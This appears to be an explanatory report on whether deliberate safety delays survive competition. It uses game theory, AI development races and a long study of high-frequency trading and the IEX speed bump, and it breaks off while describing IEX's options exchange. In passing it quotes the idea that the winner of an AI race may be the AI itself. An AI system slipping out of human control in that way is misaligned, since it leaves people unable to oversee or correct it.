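# Whether deliberate delays survive when speed confers a competitive advantage

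## What a deliberate delay buys and what it costs

A deliberate delay is an intentional pause between a decision and its execution, or between one stage of a technology's development and the next. Its usual purpose is to leave time for someone to notice a mistake and stop it. Firms, armed forces and states all use such pauses, and all compete with rivals who may prefer not to use them.

Gmail's "Undo Send" feature holds an outgoing message for 5 to 30 seconds so that the sender can call it back, according to the newsletter Design Project. This delay has very little downside, because the recipient loses almost nothing by reading the message half a minute later and nobody is competing to get a message in first. In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch suggest a similar delay before a social media post appears.

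The same thirty-second delay on a trader's instruction to withdraw an offer to sell shares would still allow time to catch typing errors, but it could also cost the trader money. If good news makes the shares worth more than the posted price, the trader will want to withdraw the offer. While the instruction waits, a faster rival with no such delay can buy at the old price and keep the difference, a practice traders call latency arbitrage.

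A delay is *unilateral* if one trader pauses while everyone else remains free to act at full speed, and *coordinated* if a market rule, a law or a treaty makes all the relevant rivals pause at once. The economist Schelling (1973) made the same distinction in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, using an example unrelated to time. After a stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green, *Newsweek* asked why professionals still played without helmets. Some players believed that a helmet would make them less efficient and put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that going without was foolish, but said that he did so because the others did and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet. In secret ballots, according to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour such a rule.

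The same delay can be coordinated in one contest and unilateral in another. In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle describe a stock exchange that sends every electronic trade through thirty-eight miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a box. This is a speed bump, which *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) defines as a deliberate delay in processing the messages that carry orders to an exchange. The delay is coordinated among traders on that exchange, since none of them can avoid it, but unilateral in the exchange's competition with other exchanges.

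### Delay in deciding and delay in developing

The definition above covers two kinds of delay, and people often apply arguments about one to the other without noticing. An *execution delay* comes between an order and the act, as with the held email, the coiled cable, or the minutes in which a president considers whether to fire missiles. A *development delay* holds back the technology itself, for example while engineers finish testing it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) separates the two for military AI, treating the pace of battlefield operations as one danger and the rush to field new systems before rivals do as another.

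His example of hurried development is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members in April 2000. According to the programme manager, the pressure came from a funding deadline rather than an enemy. Pressures other than competition can therefore shorten a delay, so removing competition does not guarantee that people will take their time.

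Evidence about execution delays does not automatically apply to pauses in development. An exchange applies its execution delay to every order, so researchers can compare trading before and after the delay was introduced. A development pause may happen only once, with nothing to compare it to. An owner who cancels an execution delay returns to full speed at once, but a laboratory that pauses for six months cannot recover that time. An execution delay catches a mistake in a single decision, while a development pause may catch a defect that every copy of the system would otherwise share.

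### Abandonment and displacement

Competition can end a delay in two ways. The owner may drop it, or may keep it and gradually lose the business or territory to faster rivals.

In Schelling's hockey story, Green's teammate Don Awrey told *Newsweek* that he would start wearing a helmet and did not care what anybody said, but Schelling noted that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he wore none. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, raised a similar worry on a larger scale. In a remark that Scharre quotes, he asked how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster "even if they're bad". The fear is that the United States would drop its own human checks to keep up.

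Displacement takes longer. Scharre notes that China's share of world manufacturing output fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent by 1900, after Europe had industrialised. China did not choose that lag as a safety measure, so the case shows how much a slow country can lose, but not how often deliberate caution leads to losses that large.

A delay can disappear because a competitor abandons it for fear of being displaced, or because a competitor keeps it, is displaced and closes. An observer who looks only at the surviving competitors can easily confuse the two, since few survivors have delays in either case. The remedies differ, though. A competitor that abandoned a delay out of fear may resume it once rivals give credible assurances, but assurances can't help a firm that has already closed. Abandonment is probably more common, since most owners can see displacement coming and will give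 way first, but that is a guess about behaviour and needs to be checked against the cases.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule gives the conditions under which a lone delay is worth having. It pays if

(fall in the probability of an error) × (loss from an error) > (rise in the probability of losing the contest) × (prize).

In an invented example, two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If one side delays while the other races, its chance of losing rises by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.30 × 100 = 30. The delay also cuts its chance of a serious error by 2 percentage points. If such an error does 1,000 in damage, the delay saves an expected 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. This is less than the 30 lost, so delaying alone isn't worthwhile. If both sides delay, neither gains on the other, so each saves the 20 without losing the 30.

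Suppose instead that the error causes a loss of 2,000. The delay then saves 40, which exceeds 30, so it is worthwhile even for a side that adopts it alone. The break-even loss is 1,500. Rivals who skip the delay when the loss is larger than that are making a mistake, but when it is smaller, a competitor benefits from delaying only if its rivals delay too.

The rule leaves out the ordinary drawbacks of lateness, such as the annoyance of a held email. It treats a loss of 1,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100, which is doubtful if the larger loss would destroy the competitor. It also needs probabilities that nobody has measured for nuclear war or advanced AI, though people reach verdicts anyway. Lawfare quotes US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment being the match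 between what a system does and what people intend). In the rule's terms, he thinks the right-hand side is larger. That could be true if the US alone delayed, but it may not be true of a delay that also bound China.

### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The table shows what one side gains or loses compared with both sides racing. All the figures are invented. The last column changes one assumption, explained below.

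| | Own error, loss of 1,000 | Own error, loss of 2,000 | Shared accident, loss of 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side delays, rival races | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| This side races, rival delays | +30 | +30 | +50 |
| Both delay | +20 | +40 | +60 |

In the column for an own error with a loss of 1,000, each side does better by racing, whether its rival races (0 against −10) or delays (+30 against +20). Both therefore race and end at 0, although both would prefer the +20 of mutual delay. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its payoffs, which here run from best to worst as racing while the rival delays, mutual delay, mutual racing, and delaying while the rival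 races.

Mutual racing is an *equilibrium* here because neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual delay is not an equilibrium, since either side could move from +20 to +30 by racing instead. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and it does not reliably predict what people will do. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row, and the players did not defect every time. With an error loss of 2,000, the dilemma disappears because delay is the better choice whatever the rival does.

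For the last column, suppose that the error is an accident that hurts both sides equally and that one side racing creates most of the risk. The chance of the accident is 6 percent if both race, 4 percent if only one does, and zero if both delay. Delaying while the rival races removes 2 points of risk, worth 20, but gives up an advantage worth 30, for a net loss of 10. Delaying when the rival also delays removes the remaining 4 points, worth 40, and gives up the same 30, for a net gain of 10. So each side wants to delay if the other delays and to race if the other races. This is an *assurance game*, also known as the stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one where both delay and one where both race, and both sides prefer the first.

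The obstacle to delay in an assurance game is doubt about the other side. With these numbers, a side that gives its rival an even chance of holding back expects 25 from either choice, and if it thinks the chance is any lower, it should race. Restraint is still much easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that feels sure its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat. A treaty may therefore only need to let each side see that the other is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has to penalize cheating.

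In a third kind of race, delay catches too few errors to outweigh its ordinary drawbacks, so both sides do better if both race than if both delay. Game theorists call this deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has payoffs of this kind in each round, and mutual restraint is better only because risk builds up over the whole race.

Much of the disagreement over racing to build advanced AI is about which game the players are in. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that two countries can get stuck in a position where neither can change course alone without losing, though both would gain by changing together. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Formal race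 models specify the conditions for each answer, but the table already shows that the disagreement is about how bad a shared accident would be and how much winning alone is worth.

With more than two competitors, it also matters how large a group must be for its members to gain by restraining themselves while everyone else carries on. Schelling called the smallest such size *k*. If *k* equals the whole population, a single holdout ruins the agreement. If it is smaller, a partial agreement can benefit its members, even if they resent the free riders. Sometimes no group is large enough. In Schelling's example of whaling, if enough vessels hunt without limit, those that respect a quota gain nothing by it, however many they are. Calling a delay coordinated because it binds "all the relevant rivals" therefore requires working out which rivals are relevant in each case.

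### What to ask of each case

In latency arbitrage, the prize for each trade is nearly winner-take-all, because the first order to arrive gets the bargain and an order that comes a moment later gets nothing. Whether the same is true of AI is an open question. Advocates of racing expect the first developer of human-level AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that such dominance may require a very long lead, and that being one step ahead might confer little. A smaller prize shrinks the right-hand side of the rule and makes lone delays easier to sustain.

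Delay is less risky for a party that can recover from moving late. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling argued that if two duellists were each sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by firing first or have much reason to fear that the other might. A state is in that position if its nuclear forces can survive an attack; otherwise it is under pressure to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. In AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that laggards could catch up by stealing a leading model or by training their own on its outputs, though they allow that better security might prevent the theft.

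A trader who mistypes an order pays for much of the mistake, and so has a reason to guard against it. An accident with a very powerful AI system could harm people who had no part in building it. If an error costs its maker 1,000 and bystanders another 1,000, the maker in the example above counts only its own saving of 20 from the delay. That is less than the contest cost of 30, so it races, even though the full saving is 40. The contest cost is also not a loss to the two rivals combined, since what one loses the other wins. An essay in TIME discusses the related question of how far one party's spending on safety lowers the risk for everyone, and adds that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

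A shared delay is easier to sustain when others can see it and someone can enforce it. A referee can easily see whether a hockey player is wearing a helmet. Schelling contrasted such visible choices with ones that people can hide, such as carrying a loaded gun, and a pause inside a rival's software or command system is much closer to the hidden kind. Detecting a violation is also of limited use unless someone can act on it. Scharre points out that when automated trading produced sudden crashes, regulators could impose automatic halts on the whole market. States have no regulator above them, so any delay that binds them all has to come from the states themselves.

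## How a tiny speed advantage pays in electronic trading

The trader in the earlier example, whose offer to sell went out of date while the instruction to cancel it waited, was using a *continuous limit order book*. Most large financial markets use one. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security at a stated price or better, and the book is the exchange's list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Traders can add or cancel offers at any moment during the trading day.

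Suppose several people are offering to sell a share at £10.02, the lowest price on offer. When somebody sends an order to buy at that price, the seller who posted first trades first. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so two messages never tie. Trading floors used similar rules, but a computer applies them to time differences too small for a person to notice.

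Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that post a price at which they will buy, say £9.98, and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, say £10.02. They hope to earn the difference, or *spread*, from investors who want to trade straight away.

### One race, step by step

A *stale quote* is a posted offer whose price no longer reflects public news. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013; revised version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2015) gives an example from 9 August 2011. At 1:51 p.m. Chicago time, the price of a Chicago-traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumped by about 2.5 index points. The price of SPY, a fund that follows the same index but trades in New York, had not yet moved. One share of SPY tracks a tenth of the index, so each share was worth about 25 cents more than before.

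A market maker in New York that sees the jump now has an offer to sell SPY about 25 cents too cheaply. It sends a message to cancel the offer and post a higher one. Other trading firms that have seen the jump send orders at the same moment to buy at the old price.

If the cancellation arrives first, the buyers get nothing. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gets the shares at the old price and can sell the future in Chicago to lock in the profit. The market maker then gets a notice that it canceled too late, and the other buyers get notices that their orders failed. Traders also call this form of latency arbitrage "sniping."

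The market maker usually loses the race, even with equipment as good as anyone's, because it is one firm against many. In a talk called *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) puts its chance of losing at (N − 1)/N when N equally fast firms take part, which is 90% with ten firms.

### Why the race arises without any secrets

Economists have long known that a market maker loses money to people who know something it doesn't. Budish and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if nobody knew anything extra. In their model, everyone sees the same public signal of a security's value at the same instant, and anyone can resell the security at that value for free. Competition between market makers ought to push the spread down to zero, but it doesn't, because the signal sometimes jumps and leaves a stale quote behind. The spread settles where

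λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2).

The left side is what a market maker earns from ordinary investors, which is the rate at which they arrive, λ_invest, times half the spread *s*. The right side is what snipers can take from its quotes, which is the rate of jumps, λ_jump, times the probability that a jump *J* exceeds the half-spread, times the average profit when it does.

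Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 investors arrive each hour and that the value jumps ten times an hour, by 11 cents each time. The equation gives a half-spread of 1 cent, so the investors pay 100 cents an hour. Each jump is worth 10 cents to whoever wins the race, because a sniper must pay the 1-cent half-spread to capture the 11-cent move. The ten jumps are therefore also worth 100 cents an hour.

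If ten firms are equally fast, one can post quotes while the other nine try to snipe them. The market maker collects 100 cents an hour, loses nine of the ten races at a cost of 90, and keeps 10. Each sniper wins one race an hour and also makes 10. No firm gains by swapping roles, so the spread stays where it is. If the market maker charged less, it would earn more as a sniper.

In the equation, the total prize depends on how often investors trade and on how often and how far the value jumps, but not on the firms' speed. If all ten firms buy a faster connection, each still wins one race in ten, but a firm that keeps its old connection wins none, so each firm pays for speed. New firms join until each firm's earnings only just cover its equipment. If the equipment costs each firm 10 cents an hour, ten firms can stay in business, and together they spend the investors' whole 100 cents on speed.

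Budish and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, since the firms would all be better off if they could commit not to invest in speed. Their best-known example is a cable that Spread Networks finished in 2010, at an estimated cost of $300 million, along a nearly straight line between New York and Chicago. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that "anybody pinging both markets has to be on this line, or they're dead." By 2013, microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, making the cable obsolete.

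The race also makes it more expensive to trade in bulk, because it leads market makers to offer smaller amounts. A sniper takes the full amount of a stale quote, so a market maker that doubles the size of its quote doubles its possible loss. But its income doesn't double, because few investors want to trade such large amounts.

### The S&P 500 future and the fund, 2005 to 2011

Budish and colleagues compared the future with SPY to see whether real prices behave this way. Over a day, an hour or even a minute, the two prices move almost perfectly together. But in 2011 the correlation between their movements was only about 0.1 over 10 milliseconds and below 0.01 over 1 millisecond. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York, which explains part of this. However, the correlation over 4 milliseconds was close to zero even after they adjusted the clocks for the distance.

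Every such gap is a chance to buy in one market and sell in the other. In 2005 the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted 7. The typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or less than a cent per share of the fund. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. The researchers valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

The profit on each opportunity did not shrink as firms got faster, as it would be expected to if competition were reducing it. This is good evidence for the model's claim that extra speed only changes who collects the profit. But these figures come from comparing prices in two markets, so they show that an opportunity existed, not who raced for it or who lost.

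### Races in the London messages

An ordinary record of an order book contains only messages that changed the book, so if a firm tries to snipe a quote and arrives too late, its order leaves no trace there. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* likens this to seeing only the winner of a race. However, the exchange sends the late firm a notice of failure and keeps a copy.

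*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used those notices. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed companies. The data cover 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock time-stamped them at the outer edge of the exchange's system, the last point at which a firm's own equipment makes any difference.

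Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded while another failed. All of them could be trying to trade, or some could be trying to cancel. They also had to act at the same time, which the researchers defined as the second message arriving too soon for its sender to be reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to answer a message, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond, so the usual window was a little under 200 microseconds. The researchers capped it at 500.

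For an average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British shares, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within even the longest window, so coincidence can't explain the number of races. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. The races were so close that small random differences in how long the exchange's computers took to pass messages along let the message that arrived second win about 4 percent of the time.

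Together, the races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted 0.043 seconds of the trading day but made up about 22 percent of the value traded. The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them because the price then moved the wrong way.

Profits from all the races equal 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of the total value traded, a cost of £41,900 for every £1 billion. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would make it 17 percent cheaper for investors to trade immediately. This estimate comes from a model that assumes market makers would pass the saving on, not from observing a market without races.

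They estimate the prize at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the central world estimate is $7 billion. The world figures are much less certain than the London ones because they rest on the assumption that profits elsewhere have the same relationship to trading volume and volatility as on one exchange in 2015. The world figures also exclude bonds, currencies and futures.

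### The case for fast trading

High-frequency trading firms, which trade by computer at very high speed, dispute this. Bill Harts, who ran the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for these firms, said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, gives the broader defence that fast trading makes markets more efficient and more liquid, meaning easier to trade in without moving the price.

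There is good evidence that the move from human to electronic trading made investing cheaper, and Aquilina and colleagues accept this. But they note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. The fall is therefore a strong argument for replacing trading floors with computers, but a weak one for shrinking margins from 50 microseconds to 5. Budish and colleagues argue that spreads are wider than they need to be, without claiming that they have widened over time.

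The defenders can also cite the critics' own data on price discovery, the process by which news gets into prices. A price gap between the future and the fund typically lasted 90 milliseconds less in 2011 than in 2005, so the New York price was out of date for less time. But it is hard to see what an ordinary investor gains from that. Budish notes that a company reports its earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, after the market has closed.

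A more promising defence of speed is that it helps market makers protect themselves, though in London the protection was small. Market makers who can cancel stale quotes sooner should be able to charge investors less. The six London firms that won the most races tried to cancel in about 35 percent of the races involving their own quotes, compared with about 8 percent for everyone else. But the fast firms lost almost as much as the slow ones when others traded against their quotes. Market makers also need this protection only because other firms use the same speed to trade against stale quotes.

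The two sides are partly talking about different things. Electronic trading can have saved investors a lot of money even if the race for the last few microseconds costs them a little of that. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both "myth" and "rigged", Michael Lewis's word for the market in *Flash Boys*.

### What a slower firm loses

The London data separate the six firms that won the most races from all the others. The last two rows of the table give a firm's average result when someone accepted its posted offer, calculated as the half-spread it earned minus how far the price moved against it over the next ten seconds.

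| Aquilina and colleagues, London, 2015 | Top six firms | All other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of races won | about 80% | about 20% |
| Share of the posted offers that others took in races | 42% | 58% |
| Tried to cancel when a race involved their quotes | 35% | 8% |
| Result in races (basis points) | −1.70 | −1.93 |
| Result outside races (basis points) | +0.35 | +0.15 |

A firm that depends on sniping for its profits has to be fast. In nine races out of ten, the first message to succeed beat the first to fail by less than about 200 microseconds. A sniper that held each order back for that long, perhaps to run an extra check, would have lost most of the races it had been winning. Budish and colleagues add, outside their formal model, that because "error checking takes time", the race gives firms a reason to run less reliable software.

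Market makers lose little money by being slow. Across all their trades, the slower firms did worse than the top six by about 0.2 basis points, or £22 on every £1 million. Aquilina and colleagues show that such firms can survive in the model. In the invented example, a slow market maker loses all ten races and gives up the whole 100 cents it collects. A fast one keeps 10 cents but spends them on equipment, so both break even. The researchers suspect that slow firms rarely try to cancel because somebody has already taken a quote by the time they know it is stale, and that they treat the loss as a cost of doing business.

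A delay that only one firm adopts would displace a sniper almost at once, but a market maker could keep operating with it for years. The common saying that the slow lose in electronic trading is true of the small group of firms whose whole business is to arrive first. Four of the top six firms did most of the sniping, taking 57 percent of what was traded in races and supplying only 11 percent of it.

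Many others can ignore the race. About a quarter of the companies in the FTSE 250, the index of the next-largest British shares, had few races or none. A household that buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence towards the cost of sniping, and Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary savers need not worry about it. A pension fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000, which is enough to notice. To avoid that cost, the fund would have to trade somewhere with different rules, such as an exchange with a speed bump or one that collects orders and executes them together in a batch auction. Buying faster computers would not help, because the fund pays through the spread that market makers charge everyone.

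## The IEX speed bump and its disputed effects

The best-known exchange of this kind is the Investors Exchange (IEX), whose coiled cable Ohm and Frankle describe. IEX opened as a private trading venue in 2013 and became a public stock exchange in 2016, while rivals such as the New York Stock Exchange were trying to become faster. Because traders can send their orders to any of a dozen other exchanges, IEX is a good test of whether a venue can slow down alone without losing customers.

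### What the coil delays

Traders connect to IEX at a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey. The computer that matches buyers with sellers is about three miles away, in Weehawken, but every incoming order first passes through the 38-mile coil, which adds 350 microseconds. According to *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection*, by Peng, Guo and Meng, IEX needs about 300 microseconds to learn of a price change on another exchange and update its own orders, and it added 50 as a margin.

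The coil alone wouldn't stop a sniper, because a market maker's cancellation has to go through it too. If the cancellation reaches Secaucus 5 microseconds after the sniper's order, it also leaves the coil 5 microseconds after the order, so the sniper still gets the stale quote.

However, prices from other exchanges reach IEX without going through the coil, and IEX's computer can reprice certain orders as soon as those prices move. The coil therefore protects an order only if its owner leaves the repricing to IEX.

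IEX ties the price of a *pegged order* to the best prices across all exchanges. Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, and a pension fund has a pegged order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. The best bid then falls to $9.98 and the best offer to $10.00, so the midpoint drops to $9.99. A sniper tries to sell to the fund at $10.01 before IEX updates the order's price.

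| Microseconds after the fall | With the coil | Without the coil |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The sniper's order enters the coil | The sniper sells to the fund at $10.01 |
| 300 | IEX lowers the fund's bid to $9.99 | IEX is too late to help the fund |
| 550 | The sniper's order leaves the coil and finds no bid at $10.01 | |

To beat the repricing, the sniper's order would have to enter the coil more than 50 microseconds before the price fell.

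### The signal and the D-Limit order

A sniper can often predict a price change instead of waiting to react to it. When a share is about to fall, the best bid usually disappears from one exchange after another, and a fast trader who sees the first few disappear can guess that the rest will follow. According to Peng and colleagues, the proportion of IEX's midpoint orders harmed by such a price move rose from 3 percent in January 2014 to 11 percent in July.

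IEX responded that November with a formula called the crumbling quote signal. In the first version, the signal came on when the number of exchanges showing the best bid had dropped by at least three in 5 milliseconds, and it stayed on for 10 milliseconds. By March 2017 the formula estimated the probability of a price change from how many of eight exchanges were still at the best bid and the best offer, and how those numbers had just changed. The signal then stayed on for 2 milliseconds or until the price moved. While it is on, IEX holds certain pegged orders at a slightly less generous price, so the sniper can't trade at the old one. The formula makes many mistakes. Peng and colleagues report that IEX set the threshold for turning the signal on at the point where correct warnings and false alarms were equally common.

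At first the signal protected only hidden orders, which made up about 70 percent of IEX's volume in late 2016, compared with 20 percent or less on other exchanges. In August 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, approved the Discretionary Limit or *D-Limit* order, which extends the protection to visible orders. A D-Limit order works like an ordinary limit order until the signal comes on, and then IEX moves it one price step away, usually a cent. A bid of $10.00 becomes $9.99, and a seller whose order is still in the coil misses the $10.00 price.

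The coil slows everyone equally, but D-Limit gives the advantage to whoever posted the quote. The held email gives a person time to reconsider, whereas IEX's computer acts as fast as it can and holds back other people's orders so that it can act first. IEX's success is therefore only indirect evidence about delays that slow down the people who adopt them.

### What happened to trading costs

In 2016 IEX moved shares from its private venue to its new exchange in alphabetical order by ticker symbol. A share's ticker symbol is unrelated to its trading costs, so researchers could compare shares that had moved with those that had not yet moved.

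Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average after the move, and fell further for shares that had already traded heavily on IEX. *Adverse selection*, the loss a trader takes when the price moves against it after a trade because the other side knew more, also fell. Price discovery improved on average, but for the shares most active on IEX, each price movement became more closely related to the one before, which usually means that prices are absorbing news less efficiently.

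In *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, Zhu studied the same phase-in and found that shares became easier to trade and sniping declined, both on IEX and across the market, with no drop in overall trading. The gains were larger for volatile shares and for trades on exchanges closer to IEX.

The phase-in has a weakness as a test of the delay, because IEX had run the same 350-microsecond delay on its private venue since 2013. For each share, the 2016 phase-in changed IEX's legal status. Under the US order protection rule, a trading venue may not fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on any exchange, so other venues now had to respect IEX's quotes. The studies measure what happened when a venue that already had a delay gained this protection. Hu partly supports that reading by linking the improvements to a fall in "sweep risk" (roughly, the risk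 from orders that hit several venues at once) after IEX became an exchange.

Zhu also looked at NYSE American, an exchange that introduced an almost identical delay in 2017, and found no significant change in trading costs or price discovery there or elsewhere. If the delay alone produced the gains at IEX, NYSE American should have shown some too. But it handled less than half a percent of US trading, so a real effect might have been too small to detect. It also differed from IEX in location and some design details.

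Peng and colleagues compared IEX with nine other large exchanges between January and March 2017. For small and medium-sized companies, IEX had some of the lowest adverse selection. For the largest companies, it did better than most exchanges when prices were measured over the first 5 seconds after each trade, but not consistently over longer periods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the phase-in because traders choose where to send their orders. If patient investors prefer IEX, losses there would be low even without a coil. The comparison also can't separate the coil's effect from the signal's, since both were operating throughout.

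The evidence that such a delay does harm comes mostly from theory. Zhu's model of two exchanges, one with a delay, predicts that the delay improves price discovery but makes trading harder. The second prediction is the opposite of Zhu's own finding on trading costs at IEX. In the model, investors who research companies gain at the expense of high-frequency traders, while uninformed investors may gain or lose. Zhu also describes a model by Aoyagi in which a speed bump makes it cheaper to become faster than rivals, so firms buy more speed. In some shares, this effect could outweigh the benefits of the delay.

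Zhu's data also provide little evidence that IEX's customers would have benefited from faster trading. When two other exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE National, moved to faster technology, high-frequency trading increased slightly, but trading costs and price discovery did not change significantly.

### The complaint about vanishing quotes

Critics of IEX complain that its prices can disappear before anyone can trade at them. In 2016, US rules required exchanges to fill orders immediately, so the SEC had to reinterpret "immediately" to allow a deliberate delay too short to matter. Charles Jones, a finance professor, wrote to the SEC that the delay was long enough to matter and could make trading harder. The investment firm AQR Capital Management argued that a delay aimed at snipers could also discourage market makers. Peng and colleagues reply that traders cancel quotes very quickly on every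 exchange, and that older rules gave market makers up to 30 seconds to respond to an order from another market.

The D-Limit order made the complaint more serious because the order applies to prices that IEX displays. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-frequency trading firm, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the SEC's approval, and lost in 2022. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) recounts the evidence that persuaded the Washington court in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a later case about options. The signal was on for 0.007 percent of the day, or less than two seconds, but 24 percent of trading on IEX took place then. The court reasoned that traders could trade in such short periods so often only by incredible luck or with technology that times orders to the microsecond.

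This is strong evidence that fast traders target those moments, but it doesn't show that all of the 24 percent was sniping. When a fund buys a large block of shares on several exchanges at once, it uses up the offers there, which can turn on the signal. If the fund's order to IEX is still in the coil, the D-Limit offer it was meant to fill moves to a higher price. A careful broker can avoid this by sending the IEX order first. Citadel Securities argued in the options case that ordinary investors also trade most actively when prices are changing, but it offered no data, and the court dismissed the point as speculation.

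### Ten years of market share

The trade press and IEX's website give very different figures for IEX's market share. In Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025), IEX's president, Bryan Harkins, put its share of all US stock trading at 3.6 percent in December 2025. IEX now reports a share of 8.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026, but this counts only trading on exchanges. Slightly more than half of US trading takes place off exchanges, for example on private venues, so the second measure comes out about twice as large. The table separates the two measures and adds a May 2025 figure from Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange* (2025).

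| Period | Share of all US trading | Share of exchange trading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | about 2.0% | – | Peng and colleagues |
| October 2019 | 3.3% | 5.6% (calculated) | Zhu |
| First half of 2025 | more than 2.5% (May) | 5.6% | Markets Media; IEX |
| December 2025 | 3.6% | about 6% | Markets Media |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 8.6% | IEX |

On the same measure, IEX's share grew from 3.6 to 4.3 percent in about nine months, an increase of roughly a fifth. The 6 percent for December 2025 looks low next to 3.6 percent of all trading and may be an average over a longer period. IEX also publishes an 11.5 percent figure, which excludes opening and closing auctions and trading outside regular hours.

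Most of the recent figures come from IEX, which has an interest in looking successful. Rosenblatt's *All Market Structure Reports*, an outside source, supports one of them, Harkins's figure of 3.4 percent for November 2025. It put IEX at 3.42 percent that month, then a record.

IEX's share of exchange trading was the same in early 2025 as in October 2019. Its recent growth has come largely from displayed orders, whose share of the market quadrupled between June 2024 and December 2025, according to Harkins. D-Limit probably helped, because it protects displayed orders, but IEX had offered it since 2020, so it alone can't explain the timing of the growth.

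IEX has therefore survived for ten years as an exchange, and grown, despite slowing down alone. In terms of the break-even rule, the delay put IEX at little disadvantage in competing for customers. An ordinary investor doesn't notice 350 microseconds, and the traders who mind the delay are mainly those whom IEX's other customers want to avoid. The order protection rule also helped, because rivals could not ignore a better price on IEX. If the SEC had decided in 2016 that the delay was too long, IEX would have lost that protection.

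### The options exchange and the 2026 ruling

In January 2025 IEX asked the SEC for permission to open a second exchange, for options. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list about 11,000 shares but about 1.5 million options on them, and market makers post more than 99 percent of the quotes. One move in a share's price can force a market maker to update hundreds or thousands of quotes, and snipers can trade against any that it doesn't update in time.

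The new exchange uses the same coil and an optional tool called the Options Risk Parameter. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* explains that a published formula checks whether the best prices for an option on other exchanges have fallen out of line with the share price. If they have, IEX cancels or reprices the market maker's quote, as the market maker chose in advance.

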